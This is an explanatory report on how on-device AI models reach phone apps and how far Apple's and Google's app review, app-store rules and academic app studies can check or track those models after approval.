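# Can app stores oversee the AI models that run inside apps?

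## How an AI model gets into an app, and who can check it

Many phone and computer apps use on-device models, which are AI models that run on the user's own device. A keyboard that suggests the next word, a camera app that blurs a background and a chatbot that works on a plane can all run on the phone's own chips, without sending anything to a company's server. Most people get their apps from a store, mainly Apple's App Store or Google Play, and the stores check each app before publishing it, which is called app review. The stores also set rules for developers and show labels about data use. In the European Union, the AI Act puts legal duties on companies that make or supply AI.

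On-device models make all of these checks harder in practice, because the file that determines how the AI behaves may arrive separately from the app, and someone may replace it later. Who can check the file depends largely on how it reaches the phone.

### What a model file contains

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the results fit a large set of examples, and the developer then saves the trained model as a file. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) lists what a file in one of Apple's standard formats contains: the architecture (which operations the calculation uses, and in what order), the weights, a description of the inputs and outputs, and metadata. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

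Programmers write code as instructions, such as "if the sender is unknown, put the message in this folder", and a patient reader can trace a result back to the line that caused it. A model's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of weights, and no single weight means anything by itself. Two files with the same architecture but different weights can look the same from the outside and behave quite differently.

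*Meet Core AI* (2026), a talk introducing Apple's new software for running models in apps, shows how an app's code and a model divide the work. An engineer builds a snake game in which a model steers one of the snakes. The app's code measures the distance to the walls, the food and the other snake, and passes these numbers to the model. The model returns a score for each direction, and the code moves the snake in the highest-scoring one. Apple's programming tool displays the model file's size, its mix of operations and the form of its inputs and outputs. These details don't show how well the snake will play. The engineer finds that out by running the game, and a store reviewer with the same file would have to do the same.

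"Data, not code" is only a rough description. Agyemang and colleagues explain that since iOS 15, Apple has moved to a format that encodes the network as a program in a special-purpose language. Apple also lets model authors write custom routines for the graphics chip. Such a program does arithmetic on arrays of numbers rather than opening the camera or sending a message. Still, anyone who writes a store rule that treats code and data differently has to decide which of the two such a file is.

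### Why developers run models locally

Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026), another talk for developers, gives the usual reasons for running a model on the device: the user's data never leaves it, and the developer has no server to manage, no cost per token (cloud companies charge by the token, a fragment of text) and no network delay. Google's *About Android AICore*, a help page for Android users, adds that features keep working in airplane mode.

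In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) tested these promises by adding two language models to Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game. He estimated that buying the game's hints from a cloud company would cost hundreds of dollars a day at 100,000 daily players. Each additional hint generated on the phone costs the developer nothing. The results for speed were mixed. A hint took one to two seconds on a Pixel 7 Pro, but his original design, in which the model wrote seven complete puzzles before play began, took more than two minutes.

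Small models also make more mistakes. In 30 to 50% of early attempts, the model produced a word of the wrong length. Oliveira eventually chose the words from a fixed list and had the model write only three short hints, with stock hints for when it failed. The text a Palabrita player reads therefore depends on the surrounding code as well as the model, and a check of the model file alone would miss much of what makes the game work.

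Oliveira calls the privacy of this arrangement "an architectural fact", not just a policy promise. That is right about inference, but other code in the app can still upload the same text to a server for another purpose.

### Four routes to the device

| Route | Who holds the file before delivery | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | The store, as part of the app | The developer, by submitting a new app version |
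| Separate store-delivered package | The store, apart from the app's code | The developer, by submitting a new package or app version |
| Runtime fetch | The developer, or a host the developer chooses | Whoever controls the server and the file on it |
| System model | The maker of the operating system or browser | The same company |

**Inside the app.** The developer puts the model in the app's bundle, the folder of code, images and other files that make up the app, and uploads the bundle to the store. After review, the store publishes the app, and the user's device downloads everything together. Apple (2025) warned developers that users have to wait for the full download and that changing one file means submitting the entire app again. Resubmission helps oversight because the store always has the exact file that users run, though it does not necessarily examine that file.

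A developer can package the model separately from the app's code, and the device then downloads the package from the store's servers, either during installation or later. Apple calls these packages asset packs, and Google calls the ones that hold models AI packs. According to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, developers can update an AI pack only together with its app. Apple's *Background assets* describes packs that go through App Review but don't need a new app version. Once a new pack goes live, Apple switches every installed version of the app to it, including old ones, so an app last updated in spring may be running a model from autumn. Google also lets developers send different models to different phones, depending on memory or chip, so a reviewer's phone may run a different model from a customer's.

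**By runtime fetch.** The app arrives without the model and downloads it after installation from a server that the store does not run. Apple's *デバイスでのモデルのダウンロードとコンパイル*, the Japanese edition of a guide to downloading and compiling models, covers the steps:

1. The app downloads the model file with ordinary networking code.
2. It calls a function that compiles the file into a form the device can run.
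3. It moves the result to a permanent folder, overwriting the older copy if there is one.

The compiled model then works just as a bundled one would. The guide gives practical reasons for doing this: users need not download models they never use, different regions may need different models, and updates can arrive over the air. ContextSDK's *Safely distribute new Machine Learning models to millions of iPhones over-the-air* (2024), a software company's blog post, says more directly that developers can also improve a model this way without going through App Store release and review each time. Apple told developers that they can update asset files "at any time" if they host them on their own servers.

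Some apps use a **system model**, which the operating system or browser includes or downloads and many apps share. The app sends text to the system and gets text back, and its developer never handles the model file. On Android, a system service called AICore provides Google's Gemini Nano model and, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, handles its distribution and updates. Oliveira decided against using AICore for Palabrita partly because it offered only that model.

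System models change on the vendor's schedule. Google replaces them in the background and keeps the old version on the phone for up to three days in case the new one fails. Apple lists three versions of its system language model so far, for releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0 of its operating systems. When the 26.4 model came out in February 2026, Apple told developers to test their prompts again because the model their apps use would change as soon as a user updated the phone. An app can therefore start to behave differently even if its developer has changed nothing. Under Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, developers are still "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's user experience.

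### An example: the diary app

A diary app might use two models. The smaller is a mood classifier of a few megabytes, which the developer ships in the app's bundle. It labels each day's entry, for example as "calm", "sad" or "angry", and the app colours that day on a calendar to match. The larger is a chat model of about 2.5 GB, which the app downloads from the developer's server on first launch. The user can then chat with it about their day, online or offline.

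The sizes are realistic. The larger of Palabrita's two models is 2,583 MB. The language-learning app in Apple's talk has two models that add more than 1 GB to its size, and the speaker moves them out of the bundle so that only people who want the feature have to download them. Size limits can be another reason to keep a model out of the bundle. A developer's blog post, *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026), reports that Google Play rejected a package containing one of Google's Gemma models because it exceeded 1,500 MB.

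Suppose that six months after release the developer puts a new chat model on the server, one trained to sound warmer and keep conversations going longer. The app downloads it the next time it checks for a new file. The store page still shows the same version number and description. To replace the mood classifier, the developer would have to submit a new version of the app.

### What changes without a server

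If the diary's chat model ran on a server, every message would pass through the developer's machines. The developer could keep logs, look up a conversation after a complaint, block certain answers for everyone and shut the service down within minutes. The developer loses most of these abilities when the model runs on the phone.

When a model runs locally, the developer first loses the server logs. Oliveira counts "no server log to subpoena" as a benefit of his game, and for a diary it is a considerable one. But if a user's family reports that the chat model encouraged self-harm, the developer has no record beyond whatever remains on the phone. The developer could add code that sends conversations back, but that would sacrifice the privacy that was a main reason for running the model locally.

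Filters can still be used, but they have to run on the device. Google's AICore has built-in safety filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and it keeps no record of either. The diary app's developer would have to supply a filter with the app. If that filter missed something, the fix would have to reach each phone separately.

Withdrawing the chat model is even harder, because deleting it from the server stops new downloads but doesn't remove the copies already on people's phones. The app could check with the server at each launch whether its model is still approved, but it can't check when the phone is offline. If the developer blocks the model in that case, nobody can use it offline.

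Updates through the store's own channel also take time. In *Update latency / propagation time for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explained that review of a new asset pack usually takes under 24 hours, and an approved update can need another 24 to spread across Apple's servers. Each device then checks for updates on a schedule that depends on charging, Wi-Fi and how often the person uses the app. Someone who opens the diary app twice a year could keep a faulty model for months.

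### Four questions for any on-device model

Anyone who wants to oversee an on-device model needs to ask:

1. **Who sees the model before release?** A store may receive the file, or it may only try out the app. A reviewer could chat with the diary's model for ten minutes without the store ever holding a copy.
2. **Who learns when it changes?** The mood classifier changes only with a new app version, which the store receives. The developer can replace the chat model without telling anyone.
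3. **What do the developer and the store tell the user?** The user might want to know that the app contains a model at all, whose model it is, whether diary entries leave the phone, and when a new model has taken the old one's place.
4. **Who can withdraw it?** Removing the diary app from the store, taking the chat model off the server and disabling the copy on a user's phone are separate acts, and different parties may control each of them.

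## What studies of published apps have found

Researchers can learn about on-device models without access to a developer's or store's records by examining the apps themselves. An Android app arrives as one or more APK files, which are compressed archives that anyone can unpack. They hold the app's code, the software libraries it uses and any model files the developer shipped with it. In static analysis, a researcher inspects these contents without running the app, which makes it practical to check thousands or even millions of apps.

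### The first counts

For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their tool searched each app for known machine-learning libraries and for files whose name or folder suggested a model. File names alone would have been unreliable, because 24 of the 100 machine-learning apps the team checked by hand followed no clear naming convention.

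Researchers found models in 1,468 apps, or 3.1% of those they examined. The share was 1.4% on Google Play and 7.3% in Tencent's app store. Many of the models tracked faces, read identity cards or checked that a live person was in front of the camera. The true number was probably higher, because in a test the researchers' detection tool missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning.

Another 109 apps contained machine-learning libraries but no model file. Sun and colleagues concluded that these apps must download their models after installation. The count is a rough estimate of how many apps fetch models at runtime, because it could include apps that never use the library and it leaves out apps that ship one model and download another, as the diary app does.

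The first study of iPhone apps came three years later, partly because iPhone app files are much harder to collect. For *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues gathered 2,907 apps by September 2022. Most were top free apps, but the team also searched for apps with typical AI features and for iPhone versions of Android apps that contained models. They confirmed that a file was a working model by loading it and running it on random data.

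The study found 1,883 models in 334 apps. About 8% of the top free apps contained at least one. The models averaged 0.45 MB, which is tiny by today's standards, and most of those whose purpose the team investigated dealt with images. Some photo apps held dozens of models, and one, Facetune2 Editor, had 160.

Hu and colleagues also compared the 334 apps with their Android versions. Only 22 used exactly the same models on both systems. In 125 cases the models were completely different, and 68 of the Android versions had no on-device model. Someone who audits an app's Android version, which is easier to obtain, may therefore learn little about the iPhone version.

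*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study, led from the University of Luxembourg. The team searched 7,259,232 apps from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps for researchers. Their tool, AI Discriminator, took two months to check the apps for AI-related keywords. It identified 56,682 AI apps, about a quarter of which used cloud services instead of on-device models. In a test on 450 apps, 225 of which were AI apps, the tool raised no false alarms but missed 37 AI apps, mainly because the team had removed ambiguous keywords from its list.

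The archive also holds old versions of apps, so the team could check how often models change. For each model file, they computed a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. Of 4,818 apps that had received updates, 2,225 (46%) had also changed their models. Outsiders can therefore detect when a developer replaces a bundled model, although a new hash doesn't show whether the model behaves differently. If an app downloads its model from the developer's server, the archived package holds no record of the change.

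Hashes can also identify a renamed model, but only if it is an exact copy of a known one. Li and colleagues compared the apps' models with 90 public ones and found that 175 apps used a renamed public model.

### Using a language model to find AI

A keyword search finds only what its authors thought to list. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, instead asked a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to interpret the names they found inside apps. Their program works in four steps:

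1. It unpacks the app and lists its software packages, its calls to other software, the web addresses it contacts and its asset files.
2. It removes items that it knows have nothing to do with AI, and looks up the rest in a database of earlier results.
3. It asks the language model what each remaining item does, and then whether the item counts as AI.
4. It asks the language model to summarise the app's AI functions.

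For example, the language model identified "nlp.WordPieceModelPB" from its name as a tool for splitting text into tokens. Asking the model for an explanation before a verdict turned up more AI items than asking for the verdict first, but took almost 11 minutes per app instead of four.

The team first tested LLMAID on 382 apps from the Luxembourg collection. Two team members labelled all 49,371 extracted items by hand. LLMAID was correct for 98% of the items it classed as AI, and it found 93% of the items labelled as AI by hand. It recognised 378 of the 382 apps as AI apps. In the other four, the only clue was a file name ending in ".model".

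The researchers then ran LLMAID on 3,819 Google Play apps from 2019 to 2023 whose store descriptions suggested they used AI. Accuracy for individual items was nearly as high, at 97% and 91%. LLMAID found AI in 1,366 of these apps, while AI Discriminator, an older tool, found it in 603. LLMAID therefore found about 2.3 times as many, not "242% more" as the paper's abstract states. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only LLMAID had identified and confirmed that 83 used AI. Some of these used OpenAI's cloud service, which AI Discriminator's rules did not cover.

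| Study | Apps examined | How the team chose them | Apps with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 Android apps | New, trending or recently updated apps in three stores | 1,468 (3.1%), on-device only |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,907 iPhone apps | Top free apps, plus searches for likely AI apps | 334 (11.5%), on-device only |
| Li and colleagues | 7,259,232 Android apps | Apps in a research archive | 56,682 (0.8%), including cloud AI |
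| Liu and colleagues | 3,819 Android apps | Apps whose descriptions suggested AI | 1,366 (36%), including cloud AI |

The percentages depend heavily on how each team chose its apps and what it counted as AI, so they don't show a trend.

LLMAID found 11,081 AI items, most of them software for using AI. Only 644 were model files. An auditor could learn from such a list that an app contains face-recognition software, but not which faces it gets wrong. That requires examining apps closely, one at a time, as researchers have done with the photo models in TikTok and Instagram.

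LLMAID's summaries might still help tell users what an app contains. Liu and colleagues asked six Android developers, but no ordinary users, to compare the summaries of 20 apps with the apps' store descriptions. On average, the developers rated the summaries 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and the descriptions 6.4. The gap was smaller when they rated whether they would recommend each text to app users, with 7.5 for the summaries and 6.9 for the descriptions.

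### When the package is incomplete

LLMAID found no AI component in the other 2,453 apps (64% of the sample), even though their store descriptions suggested AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that on-demand delivery may explain this. Google's App Bundle format can divide an app into a base package and split packages, some of which may be downloaded only when the user needs a feature. If the diary app's developer put the mood classifier in an on-demand package, a researcher who collected only the base package would not find it.

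The team did not test this explanation, and there are others. A developer may run the AI on its own server, so that the app contains only an ordinary-looking web request. Developers also often obfuscate their code, scrambling the names in it to make it harder to copy, and a language model can't infer much from scrambled names. Some of the descriptions may also be false. An auditor can't tell from the base package alone whether an app falsely advertises AI or receives its model later.

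LLMAID's high accuracy scores don't account for anything missing from the packages it examined, because the people who checked its results labelled items from those same packages. A newer language model might make better guesses about obscure names, but it would still miss anything that isn't in the packages. Liu and colleagues call for tools that also collect the on-demand parts, and suggest asking developers directly.

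A package may also represent only one country's version of the app. For *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps*, Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2025) downloaded 382 apps from seven cities, including Tokyo, Santiago and Luxembourg. They collected all the copies at the same time, to avoid comparing an old version with a new one, and compared only the base packages, which should be the same everywhere. The base packages of 33 apps (8.6%) differed between locations.

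Some differences affected what the app could do. The Luxembourg version of one pizza app asked for permission to use fingerprints, while the Santiago version asked for access to the user's location even when the app was in the background. The team also found 81,963 pairs of "GeoTwins", regional versions of an app that the store lists separately. For example, the Japanese version of the game *Unison League* asks for the player's precise location, but the international version doesn't.

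Alecci and colleagues did not look for AI models, so their figures don't measure how often models differ between countries. They also left out the split packages because they expected those to differ. But an auditor who examines one copy in one country can't safely assume that everyone else has the same files. Developers can also choose models based on a phone's memory or chip, so an audit would need to record the phone as well as the country.

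Apps can also change after an auditor has collected them. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era*, a survey of the field by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes "hot-update" tools that let developers replace parts of an installed app's code without another store review. According to the survey, researchers still lack reliable ways to detect these tools.

### The missing count of generative models

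Incomplete packages are a particular problem for studying generative models, which produce text, images or other content, because these models may be delivered separately from the app, as the diary app's chat model is. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of the generative models inside store apps.

The closest studies don't measure whether app stores can oversee AI models. Wu and colleagues take their evidence on language models in apps from *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025), which examined 149 open-source Android apps. Most of these used language models as chatbots. Some called a cloud service, while others had a small model built in. Most store apps are not open source, so the 149 may not be typical.

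*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (Almulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) analyses more than a million Google Play reviews of 171 generative AI apps. The reviews show what users think of the apps, but not whether a model runs on the phone. The market research firm Sensor Tower, in its *State of AI 2026* report, predicts a record number of apps featuring terms such as "AI" or "LLM" this year. But LLMAID found no AI in nearly two-thirds of apps whose descriptions suggested it, so counting such terms is a poor substitute for examining the apps' files.

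### Encryption also keeps auditors out

Even when a researcher has the complete package, the model inside may be unreadable. Some developers encrypt their models so that competitors can't copy them. To find out how many, Sun and colleagues measured each file's entropy, which shows how random its bytes look. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A byte can take 256 values, so H ranges from 0, when all the bytes are the same, to 8, when every value is equally common. Encrypted files come very close to 8, while most unencrypted models in the study scored between 3.5 and 7.5. After ruling out compressed files, which can also score close to 8, the team counted a model as encrypted if it scored above 7.99.

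By this test, 59% of the apps with on-device models encrypted them, but only 26% of those on Google Play did. Li and colleagues used the same threshold and judged only 520 models, or 0.25%, to be encrypted. The choice of store doesn't explain this gap, because Sun and colleagues found that 23% of the distinct models in their Google Play apps were encrypted. A keyword search may miss many encrypted files because they contain little readable text. If so, encryption itself partly explains the low figure.

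Developers have good reasons to encrypt their models. Training a model can be expensive, and someone who obtains the file can more easily find inputs that fool it, which is a serious risk if the model checks people's identity. But encryption also prevents independent researchers from reading the model's structure, weights and labels. Face-recognition models, which a regulator might particularly want to test for bias, are among the hardest to inspect. More than 79% of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a supplier of face-recognition tools, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using Google's general-purpose TensorFlow.

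The file format can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues report that outsiders can't easily read the trained weights of models in Core ML, Apple's own format and the most common one in their iPhone sample. When they could not compare such a model's weights with those of an Android model, they gave both models the same inputs and compared the outputs. An auditor can test behaviour this way without seeing the weights, but the results cover only the inputs tried.

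Outsiders can still learn a little from an encrypted file by comparing hashes. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model, which checks for a live face, in 81 apps this way. Comparing hashes can also show that a developer has replaced an encrypted model between two versions of an app, but not what changed. The method stops working if developers encrypt the same model with different keys.

Growing use of obfuscation is also making outside audits harder. Wu and colleagues report that its use on Google Play has grown by 13% over the past decade. But a developer who encrypts the model on users' phones could still give the store a readable copy in confidence. A store could make this a condition of publishing the app, a power independent researchers don't have.

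## Apple's App Review and models downloaded after approval

Apple has access that independent researchers lack, because developers must submit every app to Apple before it can appear in the App Store. Apple can refuse an app or remove it later. Whether this power extends to a model that the app downloads after approval depends on the wording of half a dozen rules, and it's not always clear how those rules apply to models.

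### How App Review works

Apple reviews all apps and updates, along with in-app purchases and in-app events, according to *App Review*, its overview for developers. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* describes a malware scan of each app and a review by experts. Apple uses a mix of human review and AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

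The developer has to submit a finished app, not a trial version. If the app has a login, the developer normally supplies a demo account. Any server the app relies on must be running during the review. The developer also writes notes explaining features that a reviewer might miss.

A reviewer of the diary app could therefore try the chat model, but Apple would have a copy of only the mood classifier. Apple reviews the app again when the developer submits an update.

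Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 1,040 an hour, and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. In 2024 it reviewed about 7.7 million, according to AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*.

Apple cited the Performance section of its guidelines in 1,354,418 rejections and the Safety section in 151,159. The Performance section covers crashes and unfinished apps as well as downloaded code and hidden features, so the totals don't show how often Apple rejected an app for something it might download later.

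Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. It removed nearly all of them for fraud (90,608) or as part of a clean-up of outdated apps (72,271). The ban on downloaded code is not among the ten provisions that Apple cited most often for removals, and the tenth accounted for only 158 apps, so Apple can have cited the ban in at most 158 removals. However, it may have cited fraud instead when it removed some apps that broke the ban.

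### Which rules could apply

Apple changed its guidelines twice in 2026. The June edits concerned other matters, such as poor-quality apps and spam (MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026). *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists the seven parts that Apple edited on 16 October. Only one, the new guideline 2.5.19, directly concerns how an app may change after review. The older rules appear unchanged since April 2026.

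None of those older rules mentions weights, so the last column of this table is based on their wording, not on any published decision by Apple.

| Guideline | What it covers | Would new weights fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.2 | Downloaded "code" that adds or changes features | Probably not, if weights count as data |
| 2.4.5(iv), Mac App Store only | Downloaded code or "resources" that add functions or significantly change the app | Yes, if the change is large enough |
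| 2.3.1(a) | Hidden features, and changes not described to reviewers | Yes, if they add a feature; otherwise unclear |
| 2.5.19 | Hidden features, including those concealed in the app's code | Yes, if the developer hid the plan from reviewers |
| 4.2.3(ii) | Downloads that an app needs at first launch | Only the first download, and not always |
| 4.7 | Chatbots and some other software outside the app's main file | Probably, for a chat model |

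### Is a model file code?

Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 is the main limit on changing an iPhone app after review. Hacklines' *Fixing Section 2.5.2*, an essay on the rule's history, calls it possibly one of the most important in the rulebook. Under this rule, apps should be "self-contained in their bundles" and may not download, install or run "code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, as long as the user can see and edit the code.

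Apple can't mean its requirement that apps be "self-contained" literally. That would rule out any model downloaded after installation, yet Apple's own guide explains how to download a model and compile it on the phone. Guideline 4.2.3(ii) also sets conditions for apps that download resources at first launch. Whether the rule bars a downloaded model therefore depends on whether the model counts as "code", which the rule doesn't define.

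In July 2025, two posts on Apple's developer forum asked about downloading models after approval. In one, a developer planned to have an app download compiled models from a server after installation to improve its accuracy. The app would download no scripts or other executable code. Developer Technical Support, the Apple team that helps with programming problems, had already told the developer that, as far as it knew, the plan didn't break the guidelines and existing apps already worked this way. The developer wanted App Review itself to confirm this. The other post cited guideline 2.5.2 and asked whether a zipped, compiled model is data or code.

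App Review doesn't appear to have said publicly whether apps may download models after approval. Developers have only informal, secondhand advice that they may, and it comes from a team that doesn't decide which apps get in. Apple's programming guide also suggests that this is allowed, since Apple probably wouldn't explain how to do something its store bans, but the guide doesn't bind reviewers.

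Whether a downloaded model is code or data is less clear than the forum posts suggest. The newer model format that Agyemang and colleagues describe is a kind of program, so one could reasonably call it code. The best argument for calling it data is that it only does arithmetic, and the app's own code, which Apple has reviewed, decides what to do with the results. This argument fails if the app runs scripts that the model writes, because those scripts would be code that Apple had never seen, even if the model itself were only data.

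Treating weights as data also leaves a large gap in the rule. Guideline 2.5.2 is meant to stop an app's features from changing without Apple's knowledge, but new weights can change an app as much as new code can. If the diary's developer replaced the chat model with one trained to advise people on their medication, the app would gain a risky new function without any new code.

Treating model weights as code would not settle every case, because guideline 2.5.2 bans only code that adds or changes features. A mood classifier that makes fewer mistakes adds nothing new. The warmer chat model, which keeps conversations going longer, is harder to judge. One reviewer might see the same chat feature with a different tone, while another might say that the developer has turned a diary app into a companion app.

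Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, a post on his blog about Apple software, quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review. Shoemaker wrote the guidelines and "kept them gray on purpose", so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't argue their way around the text. He now complains that reviewers use this freedom without telling developers what they did wrong, and that a developer who misreads a rule can lose every app. Developers who build products around downloaded models face that risk too, because Apple could decide at any time that some new weights break guideline 2.5.2, without changing the rule.

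### The Mac rule is broader

Apps in the Mac App Store must also follow guideline 2.4.5(iv), which bars them from downloading "additional code, or resources to add functionality or significantly change the app" compared with what reviewers saw. Resources are the images, sounds and other files that an app's code uses, so a model file counts as a resource whether or not its weights are code.

The rule also sets a better test, which is whether the app still does roughly what it did during review. If the diary had a Mac version, the model that advises on medication would break the rule, but a retrained model that made fewer spelling mistakes would not. Whether the warmer model would break it depends on what counts as a significant change, and Apple gives no measure for that.

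Rule 2.4.5(iv) limits what a download may do to the app, but it does not ban downloaded models. Apple offers Mac developers the same tools for downloading extra content as iPhone developers, including from their own servers.

Even a well-worded rule would be hard to enforce. To show that a chat model had changed significantly, Apple would need to know how the old one behaved. If the app downloaded the old model from the developer's server, Apple may have no copy of it and may have to rely on a reviewer's memory of a short conversation.

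The iPhone, where the diary's chat model runs, has no equivalent rule. If the developer made the same change to both versions of the app, it would break a clear rule only on the Mac. Adding "resources" to 2.5.2 would close this gap in the written rules, but 2.5.2 would also need the word "significantly" from the Mac rule. Otherwise, it could prohibit a game from downloading a new level.

### Rules against hidden features

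Guideline 2.3.1(a) bans "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". As of April, it also required developers to describe all new features and product changes in their notes to App Review and make them available for testing. A new chat model could well be a "product change", whether or not it is code.

Developers write these notes when they submit something, but the rule doesn't tell them to contact Apple when they have nothing to submit, or to submit a new version of the app just to report a new file on a server. *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, an older forum thread, raises a similar problem. Feature flags are switches that let a developer turn parts of an app on or off remotely, so a feature that is off during review may be on for users later. A reviewer who knew about a flag could ask to try both settings, but a model downloaded after approval may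 not exist at the time of review.

Apple added guideline 2.5.19 in October to deal with apps that hide harmful functions, such as "nudification" (making fake nude pictures of real people), until they have passed review. Its announcement, which Tsai quotes, describes these apps as ones that "misrepresent their purpose during review".

The rule seems narrower than the announcement. According to すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策。開発者ごと追放することが決定、App Store審査ガイドラインに追加* (2026), a report from a Japanese technology site, guideline 2.5.19 repeats the ban on hidden, dormant and undocumented features. It adds that a developer who tries to conceal such features in the app's binary (the file that holds its compiled code), for instance by obfuscating the code, may lose the app and the developer account. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, also points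 out that the wording of the published rules differs from Apple's summary.

The new sentence about concealment doesn't obviously cover a chat model downloaded from a server, because the model isn't in the binary. The general ban on hidden features still could. If a developer showed reviewers a mild model while planning to swap in a sexually explicit one the next day, Apple would have a strong case, because its announcement describes this conduct. The diary's developer had nothing to hide, because the warmer model didn't exist when Apple reviewed the app. Guideline 2.5.19 prohibits deceiving reviewers, but an app can change a great deal after approval without any deception.

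Tsai doubts that the new rule will achieve much even against deception. He notes that the guidelines already banned such apps, as Apple admits in its announcement, and that App Review can punish bait-and-switch only after it has happened. In a recent case that supports him, Apple removed 19 apps with hidden deepfake tools only after an outside investigation exposed the network behind them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). But his argument is weaker when the new material has to pass through Apple's servers, where Apple can check it before users get it.

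### Chatbots and large downloads

Guideline 4.7 is the only one of the six to mention chatbots, and it doesn't define them. It lets apps offer certain software that is "not embedded in the binary", including mini apps, streaming games, plug-ins and chatbots, and makes the developer responsible for all of it. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* reports that Apple edited the rule in November 2025 to specify mini apps written in the web languages HTML5 and JavaScript.

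The rule plausibly covers the diary's chat model, since the model is outside the binary and people chat with it. A developer could object that "chatbot" means the whole feature, including the screen and the code behind it, and that most of this is in the binary. But then the rule would apply to almost no chatbot that runs on a phone.

If 4.7 does apply, the developer takes on several duties:

- **Filtering and reports.** The app needs a way to filter objectionable material and a way for users to report it, and the developer has to respond in good time.
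- **Age limits.** Users must be able to tell when the software exceeds the app's age rating, and the app must restrict access for children.
- **An index.** The developer has to provide a list of the software on offer, with links to each item.
- **Access to the phone.** The app may not open the system's own functions to the software without Apple's permission, or share data with it unless the user explicitly agrees each time.

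The reporting duty would be especially useful for an on-device model like the diary's. The developer has no server logs, so a user's report may be the only way to learn that the model has produced something dangerous. The index could become a public register of the models an app uses if Apple asked developers to include version numbers. Other parts fit badly, such as the rule that apps must let people block abusive users, which makes no sense when the only user is the phone's owner.

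None of these duties stops the developer from changing the model. Guideline 4.7 sets rules for running a chatbot, and the new model has to meet the same standards as the old one, but the guideline doesn't require anyone to test it first. It also doesn't cover the mood classifier or a model that edits photos, because neither is a chatbot.

Guideline 4.2.3(ii) only requires an app to state the size of a download and ask the user first if it needs the downloaded resources "in order to function on initial launch". The diary app downloads its chat model at first launch, but people can write entries without it, so the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Even if it does, a message such as "Download 2.5 GB of additional content?" would satisfy it. The user wouldn't learn that the content is an AI model, who made it, or that another model might replace it.

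Some broader guidelines apply whether a model comes in the app bundle or from a server. Under guideline 1.4, Apple may reject an app whose behavior risks physical harm, and 1.4.1 allows closer scrutiny of medical apps that could give inaccurate information. A chat model that encouraged self-harm or recommended the wrong dose would be a problem under these rules. Apple therefore has grounds to act against almost any seriously harmful model once it knows about it, but it has no rule on the iPhone that would bring a new model to its attention beforehand.

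### Two ways to deliver the same model

Apple says it checks new models in advance when it hosts them as asset packs, even if only outside testers will get them. The first pack for a new app must be submitted with the app, and one submission can contain up to ten packs.

Developers can instead host the model on their own server or a hired delivery network. Apple's system can also schedule these downloads in the background, but its instructions for them don't mention a review. Two diary apps could therefore use the same chat model and the same Apple software to download it, and Apple would review each new version of the model in one app and none in the other, regardless of how risky the model is.

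If the diary's developer moved the chat model into an Apple-hosted pack, Apple would receive every new version before release, so it would know when the model changed. It would also have the old and new files, which someone would need to apply a test like "significantly change". If the model stayed on the developer's server, Apple wouldn't be told when it changed and would have neither file unless it downloaded them itself.

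Apple may have a model's file without testing the model. Its instructions explain how to submit a pack and what its status is at each stage, but they don't describe any test for models. A reviewer who opened the app and chatted for a few minutes might not notice that the new model keeps lonely users talking for hours.

When a developer submits a pack without a new version of the app, Apple reviews it with the latest version, but the approved pack also goes to people with older versions. If an older version has a weaker filter or sends the model different instructions, some users will get a combination that nobody at Apple has tested.

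Users learn little about a model change, whether or not it comes with a new version of the app. When a developer releases a new version, guideline 2.3.12 requires them to describe significant changes in the "What's New" text on the store page, but they can use a generic phrase for bug fixes and performance improvements. A developer who swapped the mood classifier could easily call it a performance improvement. If the model changes without a new app version, there is no update for the developer to describe. Because iPhones update apps automatically by default, many people would never see the "What's New" text.

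How an unsafe model can be withdrawn depends on whose server it is on. If it is in a pack on Apple's servers, the developer can submit a safer replacement, which must pass review first. Apple could also stop delivering the file, since it controls the server. If the model is on the developer's server, the developer can withdraw it at once, but Apple can only ask the developer to do so or act against the app. Removing the app would punish the developer and protect new users.

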